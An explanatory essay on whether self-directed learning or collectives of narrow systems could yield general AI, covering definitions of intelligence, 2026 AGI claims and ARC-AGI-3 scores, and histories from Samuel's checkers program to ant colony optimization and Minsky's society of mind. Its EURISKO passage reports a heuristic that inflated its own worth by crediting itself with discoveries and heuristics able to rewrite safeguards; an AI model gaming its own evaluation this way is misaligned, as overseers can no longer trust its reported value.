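# Could self-directed learning or collective intelligence turn narrow AI into general intelligence?

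## What separates narrow from general intelligence, and the routes proposed between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability of a machine to perform, or quickly learn, the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. Narrow AI, the older and more common kind, performs well on one task or a small family of tasks but cannot transfer that skill to other tasks. Researchers proposed decades ago that narrow systems could become general in two ways. A system might set its own tasks, learn from the results and improve itself, or many limited systems, perhaps with people among them, might combine into a whole that is more general than its parts. Both ideas returned in a new form in the 2020s, after AI systems had become much broader by a different method, training on enormous amounts of human writing.

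A good chess program beats every human player but can do nothing else. It cannot check a lease, because it has no way to take in the text. The same person can learn chess at eight, cooking at twenty and law at thirty. Knowing chess may not help her much in court. She brings to law mostly an ability to learn, plus a few habits that are useful in several fields, such as thinking about what the other side will do next. Carrying ability over in this way is called transfer, which means success on tasks of a kind that did not appear in training.

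### What "general" can mean

The everyday way to judge whether an AI is general is to count the tasks it can do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. This kind of breadth is easy to check, but someone has to choose the tasks, and a developer can then train for them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definition, warns that performance-based definitions can be so loose that existing systems trivially pass.

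Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter replaced the list with a single score. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines this score over every environment that a computer program could describe. An environment is anything in which an agent acts, observes what happens and collects reward, such as a maze, a board game or a market. For each environment, the total reward the agent can expect to collect, on a scale where the total never exceeds one, is multiplied by a weight. The score is the sum of these products. The weight is one half raised to the power of the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and every further bit halves the weight.

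A specialist therefore gets credit only for its small part of the sum, and simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects that justification. The score is also hard to calculate, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for an arbitrary environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it is only "asymptotically computable", meaning that more computation brings an estimate closer to the true value, but there is no way to tell how close it is.

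François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC puzzles discussed below, objected to using performance to measure intelligence, because unlimited built-in knowledge or practice can produce high skill at any number of tasks with hardly any ability to generalize. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much it practiced (its experience) and how far the new tasks differ from that practice. If two systems reach the same skill, the one that needed less prior knowledge and practice is more intelligent.

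*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the opposite objection, that Chollet's definition may be so strict and so closely tied to one class of abstract puzzle that a test based on it measures aptitude for those puzzles. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, though it accepts that learning efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence.

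Suppose a system consists of ten thousand expert programs, each handling one subject, such as chess or leases, and a switchboard that sends each request to the right program. If generality is measured by counting tasks from that list of ten thousand, the system is general. By Chollet's measure it has almost no intelligence, because it cannot create a new program to play a card game invented that morning. A bright ten-year-old would fail nearly every task on the list but could learn the card game within hours. The system's score under Legg and Hutter's formula would depend on how many simple environments its programs happened to cover. Because the system is also a crude collective of narrow systems, the choice of definition largely determines whether joining specialists together could ever produce general intelligence.

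### How current systems learn

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system tries something, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to reward become more likely. The reward often comes from a verifier, which is anything that can distinguish a good answer from a bad one. Examples include the rules of chess, which determine who won; a code interpreter, which runs a program and shows whether it works; and a proof checker in mathematics. In cooking, the only verifier is a person who tastes the food, and law relies on judges, who are slow and expensive and sometimes disagree.

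A base model is a language model that has been trained on human text but not yet trained further by reward. It learns by predicting the next piece of text across a large share of what people have written. Because people have written about chess, cooking and law, it learns something about each without anyone setting out to teach it those subjects. The broad systems of the 2020s got their breadth this way. Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for its September 2026 model, credits the result to both stages and to work on alignment, the effort to make a model behave as people intend.

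An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and observing the results. The model runs within ordinary software, usually called a harness, which passes the model's requests to the tools and determines how much of its own past work the model can see at each step. The harness greatly affects the test scores discussed later.

### The routes

In self-directed learning, a system produces its own tasks, data or feedback instead of receiving them from people. Typically, it poses a problem, attempts it, checks the attempt against a verifier, learns from the outcome and then poses a somewhat harder problem. Self-play in board games works this way because the opponent is a copy of the player and so gets stronger at the same rate. The approach is appealing because the supply of practice has no obvious end. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) suggests that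 training on self-generated interaction data, in simulation and in the real world, may make up for a shortage of good human data. It remains unclear what could serve as the verifier outside games, code and mathematics, and whether skill from self-made tasks transfers to anything else. Setting its own goals is a possible means for a system to reach general intelligence, but Chollet's definition, for example, does not depend on whether a system does this.

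In a collective of AI systems, several agents divide a task, pass messages, check one another's work or vote on an answer. The hope is that the group will show collective intelligence, meaning it can solve problems better than any member could alone. Some gain is reasonable to expect, because specialists can each do what they are best at, and mistakes can cancel out when the members make different ones. Some researchers expect AGI to appear first as a network in which no single agent is general, an idea known as patchwork AGI. But a group of narrow systems needs some way to handle requests that none of its members can, and it is unclear where that ability would come from if every member really is narrow.

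Hybrids combine people and AI systems into one problem solver, sometimes called a centaur. The machine contributes speed, memory and sustained search, while the person decides what is worth doing and steps in when a situation looks unfamiliar. A hybrid is general from the start because it includes a person, so showing that it is general is easy and not very informative. It is more useful to measure whether the pair does better than the person or the machine alone.

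### The claims of September 2026

Some people think AGI is already here. At a press briefing before the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, granted that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Brockman was no more exact in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, saying that the model that crosses most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, the one before it or the one after.

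Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter. He declared that AGI "has arrived", Revell (2026) reported on 8 September in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. It was his second such declaration that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, whose headline suggests a commercial motive.

Two days later the AGI Society, which has links to a long-running AGI research conference, compared the claims with published tests. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test is generally accepted. Researchers have proposed many, including Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test and the Lovelace Test, which concerns whether a machine can originate something its designers cannot explain. The Society had evidence only from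 earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test.

Astra's own results, where they exist, are uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The Society also notes that, by OpenAI's account, a stronger internal model produced the proof that the company put forward that month for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and Astra formalized and verified it. This matters for collectives because an ability spread over several systems does not automatically belong to any one of them.

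OpenAI's own definition of general intelligence is based on economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's benchmark of professional tasks, so it is also unclear whether Astra meets that definition.

### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores measure

The most discussed evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in the series Chollet began. It puts an agent into small turn-based games with no instructions. The agent has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. People can solve all the games. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*).

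*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports results for Astra in two setups. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so they still fit. In the table, reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

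| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the adapted setup, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*. It scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's statement in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

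A gap of 30 points or more between runs of the same model is mostly due to forgetting. The standard setup is like playing an unfamiliar game while losing your train of thought after every move, with a notepad to make up for it. With the adapter, which contains no hints about the games, Astra at no reasoning effort scores 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort without it. The best adapted run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

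In July, OpenAI had made a similar case about its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol had scored only 7.8% in the official setup, which The Decoder explained discarded the model's reasoning after each action. News outlets then compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% as if both came from the same test. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake too.

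The right score depends on what one wants to know. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup because it allows like-for-like comparison between companies, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to cope with it. Deciding what to write down is arguably part of intelligence. The adapted score seems fairer for comparisons with people, since human players keep their train of thought. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than that baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines.

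That is a strong result on Chollet's terms, but it does not demonstrate AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has matched human efficiency in one family of games with fixed rules and closed goals, but its ability to acquire any human skill remains untested. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Marcus, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), called the advance impressive but expected Astra to perform best where answers can be verified and to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world.

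Other entries in ARC Prize's *Results* show that success can transfer poorly even between related tests. The October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, which consist of static puzzles, but 5.81% on the interactive games. Some of that drop may come from the setup, given the adapter's effect on Astra.

### From general to superhuman

Much of the writing of 2026 concerns a different step, from general intelligence to superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Legg and Hutter, starts from human-level AGI and examines how AI might come to exceed large organizations of people. Two of its four pathways, large collectives of agents and recursive improvement, closely resemble the routes from narrow to general intelligence, so it is easy to borrow its arguments for those routes without noticing that they assume human-level AGI already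 exists.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware (1.5 times a year), more spending (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times) together multiply effective computing power by roughly ten each year. After ten years of that growth, one could in principle run more copies of each present-day AI system than there are people. Such a population might well outdo any human institution if each copy were already general, but copies of a chess program could still only play chess. Chollet's argument against an intelligence explosion also concerns the later step, from general to superhuman intelligence, and a self-improving system that levelled off at human ability would be consistent with it. The steps need not come in order, since chess programs have been superhuman for decades without being general.

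## Programs that taught themselves, 1950 to 1997

The proposal that a machine could become generally intelligent by learning goes back to the beginnings of AI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) suggested that programmers write a program to simulate a child's mind and then educate it, instead of writing one to simulate an adult's. He supposed that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that the mechanism would be simple enough to program. He guessed, as a first approximation, that the education would take about as much work as a human child's.

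A teacher could use rewards and punishments, but Turing pointed out that these carry little information, so the machine would also need a language in which to receive instructions. It would not need eyes or legs. Turing cited the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that a pupil needs only two-way communication with the teacher.

A person would choose the child machine's lessons and judge its answers, so it would not have been fully self-directed. Researchers who wanted to do without a human teacher turned to subjects in which a computer could check its own work, starting with board games.

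### Samuel's checkers program

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel described two approaches to machine learning, and the choice between them recurs throughout the rest of this history. The first was to train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, which might eventually produce a general-purpose learning machine. The second was to build in a lot of structure for a single task, which already worked but required reprogramming for every new application. Samuel judged that computers were far too small for the general method, so he built a specialized program.

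Samuel's program looked at least three moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and assumed that each side would pick the best move for itself. Samuel called the scoring formula a polynomial, though in practice it was mostly a weighted sum. Each term measured a feature of the board, such as how many squares a side could move to, and its coefficient determined how much that feature counted. In a made-up example, a side leads by 3 in mobility, which has a coefficient of 4, and trails by 1 in control of the center, which has a coefficient of 8. Its score is 12 − 8 = +4, a slightly favorable position.

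Samuel's program had to find good coefficients without being told what they were. It compared the score of a position with the score it calculated a move later, after looking ahead again. The later score was more trustworthy because it took in more of the game. If it was higher, the terms that had counted in the position's favor needed more weight, and the terms that had counted against it needed less. The program kept a running tally of how well each term agreed with these corrections and used it to set the coefficients.

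Samuel's program practiced by playing both sides. One player, Alpha, adjusted its formula after every move, while the other, Beta, kept the same formula for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. When Alpha had failed three times, the program set the largest coefficient in Alpha's formula to zero, a crude way to get it unstuck. After 28 games, opponents described the program as a better-than-average player, but it still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one. Samuel reported that 8 to 10 hours of machine time were enough for a program to play better than the person who wrote it.

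Samuel had to supply the features himself. The program used 16 terms at a time from his list of 38. It could swap a useless term for one in reserve, but it could not invent a new one, and Samuel knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so. He also added one further term, the advantage in pieces, which learning could not alter. If the sign of that term had been reversed, the program would have become better at losing. Without the term, the program could have made its earlier and later scores agree perfectly by measuring an irrelevant constant, such as the number of squares on the board. The fixed term tied learning to the actual game, because a system that learns only from its own judgments can become consistent without becoming good.

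Samuel's follow-up, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported a much stronger program that still could not outplay checkers masters. His later epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), reported that even players below master level had found ways to lead the program into positions it handled very badly. Samuel now called the program's improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of merit in the method. Although he was one of the founders of self-teaching programs, he proposed to ask masters why bad moves are bad and to put their answers into the computer.

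### AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to remove the limit that Samuel had run into. His program AM, finished in 1976, made new concepts by altering old ones. According to Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), it started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to look for examples of a new concept, and another was to study the inverse of any interesting operation. AM got from sets to whole numbers, then to addition and multiplication. It found divisors by inverting multiplication, and it found the primes, the numbers with only two divisors, by searching for extreme cases. It went on to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

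After AM had made about 200 discoveries, Johnson reports, the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to below 10%. It began defining such things as numbers that are both odd and even.

Lenat's explanation in *EURISKO* (1983) makes AM's early success look partly like luck. AM stored each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp and made new concepts by editing the code. For example, replacing "set" with "list" throughout the test for "a set whose members are all sets" produced a test for lists of lists, which is a sensible idea. Lisp is so close to mathematics that small edits often produced meaningful mathematics. But as the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same kind of edit mostly produced junk. AM's heuristics also suited sets better than numbers, and it could not write new heuristics.

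EURISKO, its successor, treated heuristics as concepts too, so that they could alter one another. At first the results were terrible, because many heuristics were more than a page of code. Lenat spent years breaking them into small labeled parts, each with a narrow purpose, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. Edits then began to produce useful rules. EURISKO could eventually define some new kinds of part itself, but Lenat did most of the redesign that made its self-modification work.

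EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and a reasonable starting fleet. EURISKO then simulated battles for about 1,300 hours of computing time, compared winners with losers, and turned the differences into design rules. Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, mostly slow and heavily armored with many small weapons, and it won. The organizers changed the rules, and in 1982 EURISKO won again with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmored ships.

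Every 12 hours or so of machine time, Lenat went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He put the credit for the win at "about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO" and thought that neither could have won alone. The split is only his impression, but it makes the fleet a better example of a person and a program working together than of a program teaching itself. Many of the discoveries were loopholes in the rules. A hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough for the ship to fight as before.

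In other fields, EURISKO helped to find compact new circuit designs, but 500 hours of running on mathematics produced 11 valuable heuristics, none of them both powerful and specific to the subject. Whenever it altered the code that controlled its own operation, it introduced a bug. It did not begin the runaway self-improvement that the statistician I. J. Good had imagined in 1965.

One of EURISKO's failures was an early example of a lasting problem with systems that grade themselves. A new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible worth, and Lenat found that all it did was add its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. The heuristics could rewrite EURISKO's code, including any safeguard, so Lenat had to prevent them from changing a small part of the program.

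Other researchers found it hard to tell how much AM had achieved. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complained that the program's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich called it a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up experiments that would explain its successes and failures. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, credited Lenat with trying to explain those successes and failures, which was unusual in AI, but observed that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared.

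### TD-Gammon

Self-play did much better in backgammon. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Gerald Tesauro, 1995) described a program that used a neural network, a function with thousands of adjustable weights, instead of Samuel's sum of hand-written terms. The network estimated each side's chances of winning from a given position. The basic program scored the position after every legal move and chose the move with the best score. The only reward came at the end of the game, so the difficulty was working out which of the many moves deserved the credit.

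Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton had developed, deals with this by moving each estimate toward the one that follows it. For a single weight *w*, the rule is:

Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) (gₜ + λgₜ₋₁ + λ²gₜ₋₂ + …)

Here Yₜ is the network's estimate at move *t*, which can stand for White's chance of winning. The learning rate α is a small number that limits each change to the weight. Each *g* is a gradient, the rate at which the estimate for that position changes as the weight increases. The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly a correction applies to the estimates for earlier positions.

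Suppose the network gives White a 55% chance of winning in the second position of a game and 65% in the third, a difference of 0.10. Let α be 0.1 and λ be 0.7, and take a weight whose gradient is 0.20 for the first position and 0.30 for the second. The last bracket is then 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.44, and the weight increases by 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.44 = 0.0044. Updating all the weights this way raises the estimate for the second position a little, and usually the estimate for the first too. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. If the network gave White 90% and White wins, the difference is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. Over thousands of games, the results gradually affect the estimates for positions closer to the opening.

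The network began with random weights, and early games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. In the first experiments it received only the number of checkers at each location. After 200,000 games against itself, the best of these networks was a strong intermediate player, about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program that had learned from expert games. Some of its internal connections had come to resemble features an expert might have written by hand, which Samuel's program could never have produced.

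The versions that challenged champions did use hand-made features, borrowed from Neurogammon. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players. Version 2.1, with more training and a short look-ahead, lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. Tesauro reports that experts changed how they played several opening rolls after seeing the program's analysis.

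Backgammon turned out to be unusually well suited to this kind of learning. Dice push the players into positions they would not have chosen, whereas a program playing itself at a game without chance can repeat a few familiar lines of play without exposing the flaws in its strategy. Dice also make the chance of winning vary fairly smoothly between similar positions, which is easier for a network to learn than the abrupt wins and losses of chess. And because pieces move forward unless the opponent hits them, even random play eventually produces a winner, giving the network the clear result it needs to learn.

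In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) suspected that the game and the self-play mattered more than the learning rule. They made small random changes to a copy of a network, played the copy against the original, and shifted the original's weights slightly toward the copy's if the copy won. This simple method also produced a competent player. In a related experiment, a network trained against itself did better than networks trained against a fixed opponent, whether weak or strong. Pollack and Blair attributed this to self-play keeping the chance of winning near 50%.

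Tesauro replied in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”* (1998) by comparing the networks against the same benchmark program. Pollack and Blair's won 40 to 45% of their games, and his own network of similar size won nearly 56%, a difference he equated to the gap between an average player and a world-class one. Both sides seem partly right, because backgammon lets even a crude learner get quite far, but temporal-difference learning got much further.

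### Curiosity as a source of tasks

An opponent of equal strength is a convenient source of well-chosen practice, but most subjects have no opponent. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist in Munich, published what was probably the first formal answer to where a learner's tasks should come from. His system has a controller that chooses actions and a model that predicts what the system will observe after each one. The controller's reward is the improvement in the model's predictions.

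A robot might be in a room with a lamp that is always on, a coin-flipping machine and a music box. The model predicts the lamp perfectly from early on, so watching it brings no reward. It guesses coin flips wrongly half the time and can't improve, so the coin machine brings no lasting reward either. At the music box, the error might fall from 50% to 40% after some listening. That drop is the reward, and it makes the controller return to the box. Once the model has learned the tune, the reward disappears and the controller does better to look elsewhere. Schmidhuber had earlier considered rewarding the prediction error itself, but a learner rewarded that way could watch coin flips forever.

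In a 1997 extension, Schmidhuber had two learners compose small computations together and bet on the outcomes. The better predictor took reward from the other. This combined self-play with curiosity, since each learner gained by finding something the other could not yet predict. However, the early demonstrations were tiny, and progress in prediction isn't necessarily useful, since a robot could spend years learning one tune after another.

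### What the designers had fixed

None of these programs could use its skill in another subject. TD-Gammon's inputs counted checkers on a backgammon board, so it could not take in a chess position. It had not learned all of backgammon either, since Tesauro used an existing formula to decide when to double the stakes. The training method carried over more easily, and another researcher got good results with it in Othello, but had to train a separate network. Tesauro doubted that the method would work as well in chess and Go, though AlphaZero's later results did much to remove that doubt.

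EURISKO was the broadest of them, with work in eight fields, and some of its general rules about fleets still applied after the tournament's rules changed. But Lenat and his colleagues had to enter the basic concepts of each new field by hand. Schmidhuber's learner chose what to explore, but its designer decided what it could sense and do, and gave it the goal of improving its predictions.

The source of feedback was fixed too, and that may be the hardest limit to remove. Programs can practice games without limit because a computer can simulate them completely, whereas a program learning to trade might have only a fixed stock of past prices, as Tesauro noted. A simulator also contains only what its programmers put into it. Lenat observed that a discovery program experimenting in a simulation of Newton's physics might find Newton's laws, but never Einstein's.

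## Swarms, societies of mind and the arithmetic of crowds, 1785 to 2010

Samuel's, Lenat's and Tesauro's programs were single learners, even when they played against copies of themselves. The other old route toward general intelligence is to build a group that can do more than any of its members, as some insect colonies do. An ant is almost blind and has no map, yet a colony soon settles on the shortest path between its nest and a source of food. As they walk, ants leave on the ground a chemical called pheromone, which other ants tend to follow. The shorter path collects pheromone faster, so no ant has to compare two paths.

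### Finding a route with artificial ants

*Distributed Optimization by Ant Colonies* (Colorni, Dorigo and Maniezzo, 1991) began to turn this behavior into a way of computing. *The Ant System* (Dorigo, Maniezzo and Colorni, 1996), a fuller account, starts with ants that meet an obstacle. The path around one side is 1 unit long, and the path around the other is 2. At every time step, 30 ants arrive from each direction. Each walks 1 unit per step and leaves 1 unit of pheromone, which lasts just long enough to influence the next arrivals.

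At first there is no pheromone, so the 30 ants coming from each direction split evenly, 15 to each path. One step later, the ants on the short path have reached the far end, while those on the long path are only halfway. New arrivals find 30 units of pheromone at the start of the short path, 15 from the ants that set out along it and 15 from the ants that have just come through from the other side, but only 15 at the start of the long path. They choose in proportion to the pheromone, so 20 take the short path and 10 take the long one. This adds more pheromone to the short path, and eventually all the ants take it.

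The software version tackles the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip that visits every town once. For 30 towns there are about 4 × 10³⁰ possible trips. Each artificial ant builds a trip one town at a time and keeps a list of the towns it has visited. It picks the next town at random, but some towns are likelier than others. The chance of going from town *i* to an unvisited town *j* is proportional to

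τᵢⱼ^α × (1/dᵢⱼ)^β

where τ is the pheromone on the road between them and *d* is its length. The settings α and β determine how much each of these counts. When all the ants have finished, the program updates every road:

new τ = ρ × old τ + the sum of Q/L over the ants that used the road

Here *L* is the length of an ant's whole trip and *Q* is a constant, so ants with shorter trips leave more pheromone. The number ρ is the share of the old pheromone that survives, and the rest evaporates.

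Suppose two roads of equal length leave a town, each with 4 units of pheromone, and one ant takes each road. The first ant's whole trip is 50 kilometers and the second's is 100. With *Q* = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the first road now has 0.5 × 4 + 100/50 = 4 units and the second has 0.5 × 4 + 100/100 = 3. If α is 1, the next ant choosing between them takes the first road with probability 4/7. The two roads looked equally good from the town, and the first was better only because the rest of the trip was shorter. If ants then stop using the second road, its pheromone falls to 1.5 and then 0.75, so evaporation gradually erases a bad early choice.

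Dorigo and colleagues also tried versions in which ants left pheromone at every step, before the length of the trip was known. On a standard problem with 30 towns, these versions averaged trips of about 427, against 424.3 for the version described above. That version's best trip, 423.7, slightly beat the 424.6 that another team had reached with a genetic algorithm, which breeds solutions from earlier ones. But algorithms specialized for the traveling salesman problem were much faster. And when α was too high, the ants copied each other too closely and all ended up repeating the same mediocre trip.

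The method suits combinatorial optimization, the search for the best of an enormous but finite number of arrangements. Dorigo (2007), in *Ant colony optimization*, explains that users must first restate their problem as finding the best path through a network, and that the answers are approximate. Besides planning routes, the 1996 program assigned facilities to locations and scheduled jobs on machines, and its schedules were always within 10% of the best possible. The same update rule worked for all of these problems, but the program could not adapt itself to a new one. People had to design the network and a rule of thumb for recognizing promising steps each time, which Dorigo and colleagues considered the hardest part of applying the method.

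### Minsky's society of mind

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, thought that the whole human mind might be made of simple parts. The idea grew out of a robot that he and Seymour Papert built with their students at MIT in the late 1960s. The robot had a camera and a mechanical hand, and was built to copy structures made of children's blocks. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) reports that no single method was enough even for this. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape from the camera image alone, so it needed knowledge of which objects were likely to be there. It ended up with hundreds of little programs, with names such as See, Grasp and Move.

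In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky called such parts agents, though each does far less than the AI agents of the 2020s. He wrote in the prologue that each agent can only do something that needs no thought, but that joining agents "in certain very special ways" leads to true intelligence. The phrase doesn't specify which ways, and finding them is the hard part, since most ways of joining hundreds of small programs produce nothing useful.

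Minsky did suggest many of the special ways. A K-line, for example, is an agent that switches on a set of other agents. If someone frees a stuck drawer after several false starts, a K-line can record which agents were active. Switching it on when a window sticks then brings back the whole approach, including the memory of what failed. Other agents, called censors, suppress lines of thought that have led to trouble before. Managers assign work to other agents. When two agents disagree, a manager brings in a third that represents the problem differently, rather than averaging their answers or holding a vote. The new representation is meant to remove the conflict.

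Communication between agents is particularly difficult because the less an agent does, the less likely its signals are to correspond to anything another agent does. An agent that detects edges in a picture produces nothing that an agent for closing a hand can use directly. Minsky's agents therefore seldom exchange messages. They mostly switch each other on, or keep separate descriptions of the same object that change together.

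These suggestions do not form a design that someone could build. Singh, who admired the theory and worked with Minsky, found few attempts to implement much of it. The nearest large systems were blackboard systems, in which different programs read from and write to a shared store. Nobody had built one with even hundreds of programs, because most programs could not interpret what the others wrote, and those that could often conflicted. Singh thought that such systems needed better managers, with more knowledge about when to use which knowledge.

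That diagnosis seems right, but it leaves much of the original problem unsolved. A manager that could choose suitable agents for any unfamiliar task would already have much of the generality that the society is supposed to explain. Minsky avoids circularity by building managers from simple agents too and having them develop gradually as a child grows up, but he doesn't specify the process in enough detail for anyone to show that it works.

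A much smaller society of this kind does work. Copycat, which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell developed with Douglas Hofstadter, solves puzzles such as "if abc becomes aabbcc, what does def become?" Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence*, describe how its many small agents search in parallel for groups of letters and rules that might connect them. Finding a plausible group makes agents more likely to look for rules that fit it. A shared number, called the temperature, controls how randomly the agents act and depends on what they have found. No single agent picks the answer, but the agents rely on a ready-made network of concepts. When someone at a 2021 workshop asked whether Copycat could learn that network, Mitchell replied that this needed further work.

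### The web as a global brain

In the early 1980s the writer Peter Russell popularized the term "global brain" for humanity and its communication networks. In Heise's *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen liked the idea but complained that earlier proposals were unclear about how such a network would learn or think. In *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, Heylighen and Bollen (1996) borrowed a mechanism from neuroscience, where connections between brain cells strengthen when the cells are active together. A link between two web pages would similarly strengthen whenever people followed it.

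Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, tested this on a network of 150 common English nouns, with about 1,200 volunteers in two experiments. Each page showed a noun and the ten others with the strongest links from it, and the visitor clicked on the one that seemed most closely related. If a visitor went from "dog" to "cat" to "mouse", the links from dog to cat and from cat to mouse each gained 1 point. The link from dog to mouse gained 0.5, because words two clicks apart are probably also related. In the second experiment, reverse links, such as cat to dog, also gained 0.3. These smaller bonuses could bring a new link into the visible ten, and later visitors' clicks determined whether it stayed.

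The links began with random strengths, so the list for "mind" started with "table" and "order". After 4,200 clicks across the network, it started with "thought", "idea" and "knowledge". The two experiments had different visitors and different random starts, yet the unplanned groups of related words they produced overlapped by 76%.

The experiments also had a problem like that of the ants that copied each other too closely. Popular words attracted more and more visitors, and rarely visited ones had little chance to improve their links. The reverse links helped by leading some people out of the popular areas. Unlike pheromone, link strengths did not evaporate, so as they grew, a bonus of 1 made less and less difference and the network largely stopped changing.

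Heylighen and Bollen hoped that the web would eventually think and not only remember. A search would activate some pages, which would pass activation along their links, more of it along the stronger ones. A page that received activation from several other pages would probably be relevant. Someone who searched for "dog", "licking" and "mirror" might find a page about animals touching glass, even if it contained none of those words. They also imagined software that would discover new concepts and rules in the web's contents.

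The word experiments tested only the learning mechanism, and the network learned what its visitors already knew. Combining their knowledge is still useful, since no single visitor could have organized the whole web. But the network was general only because it included people, so the global brain was an early proposal for a very large hybrid of people and machines.

### When majorities are right

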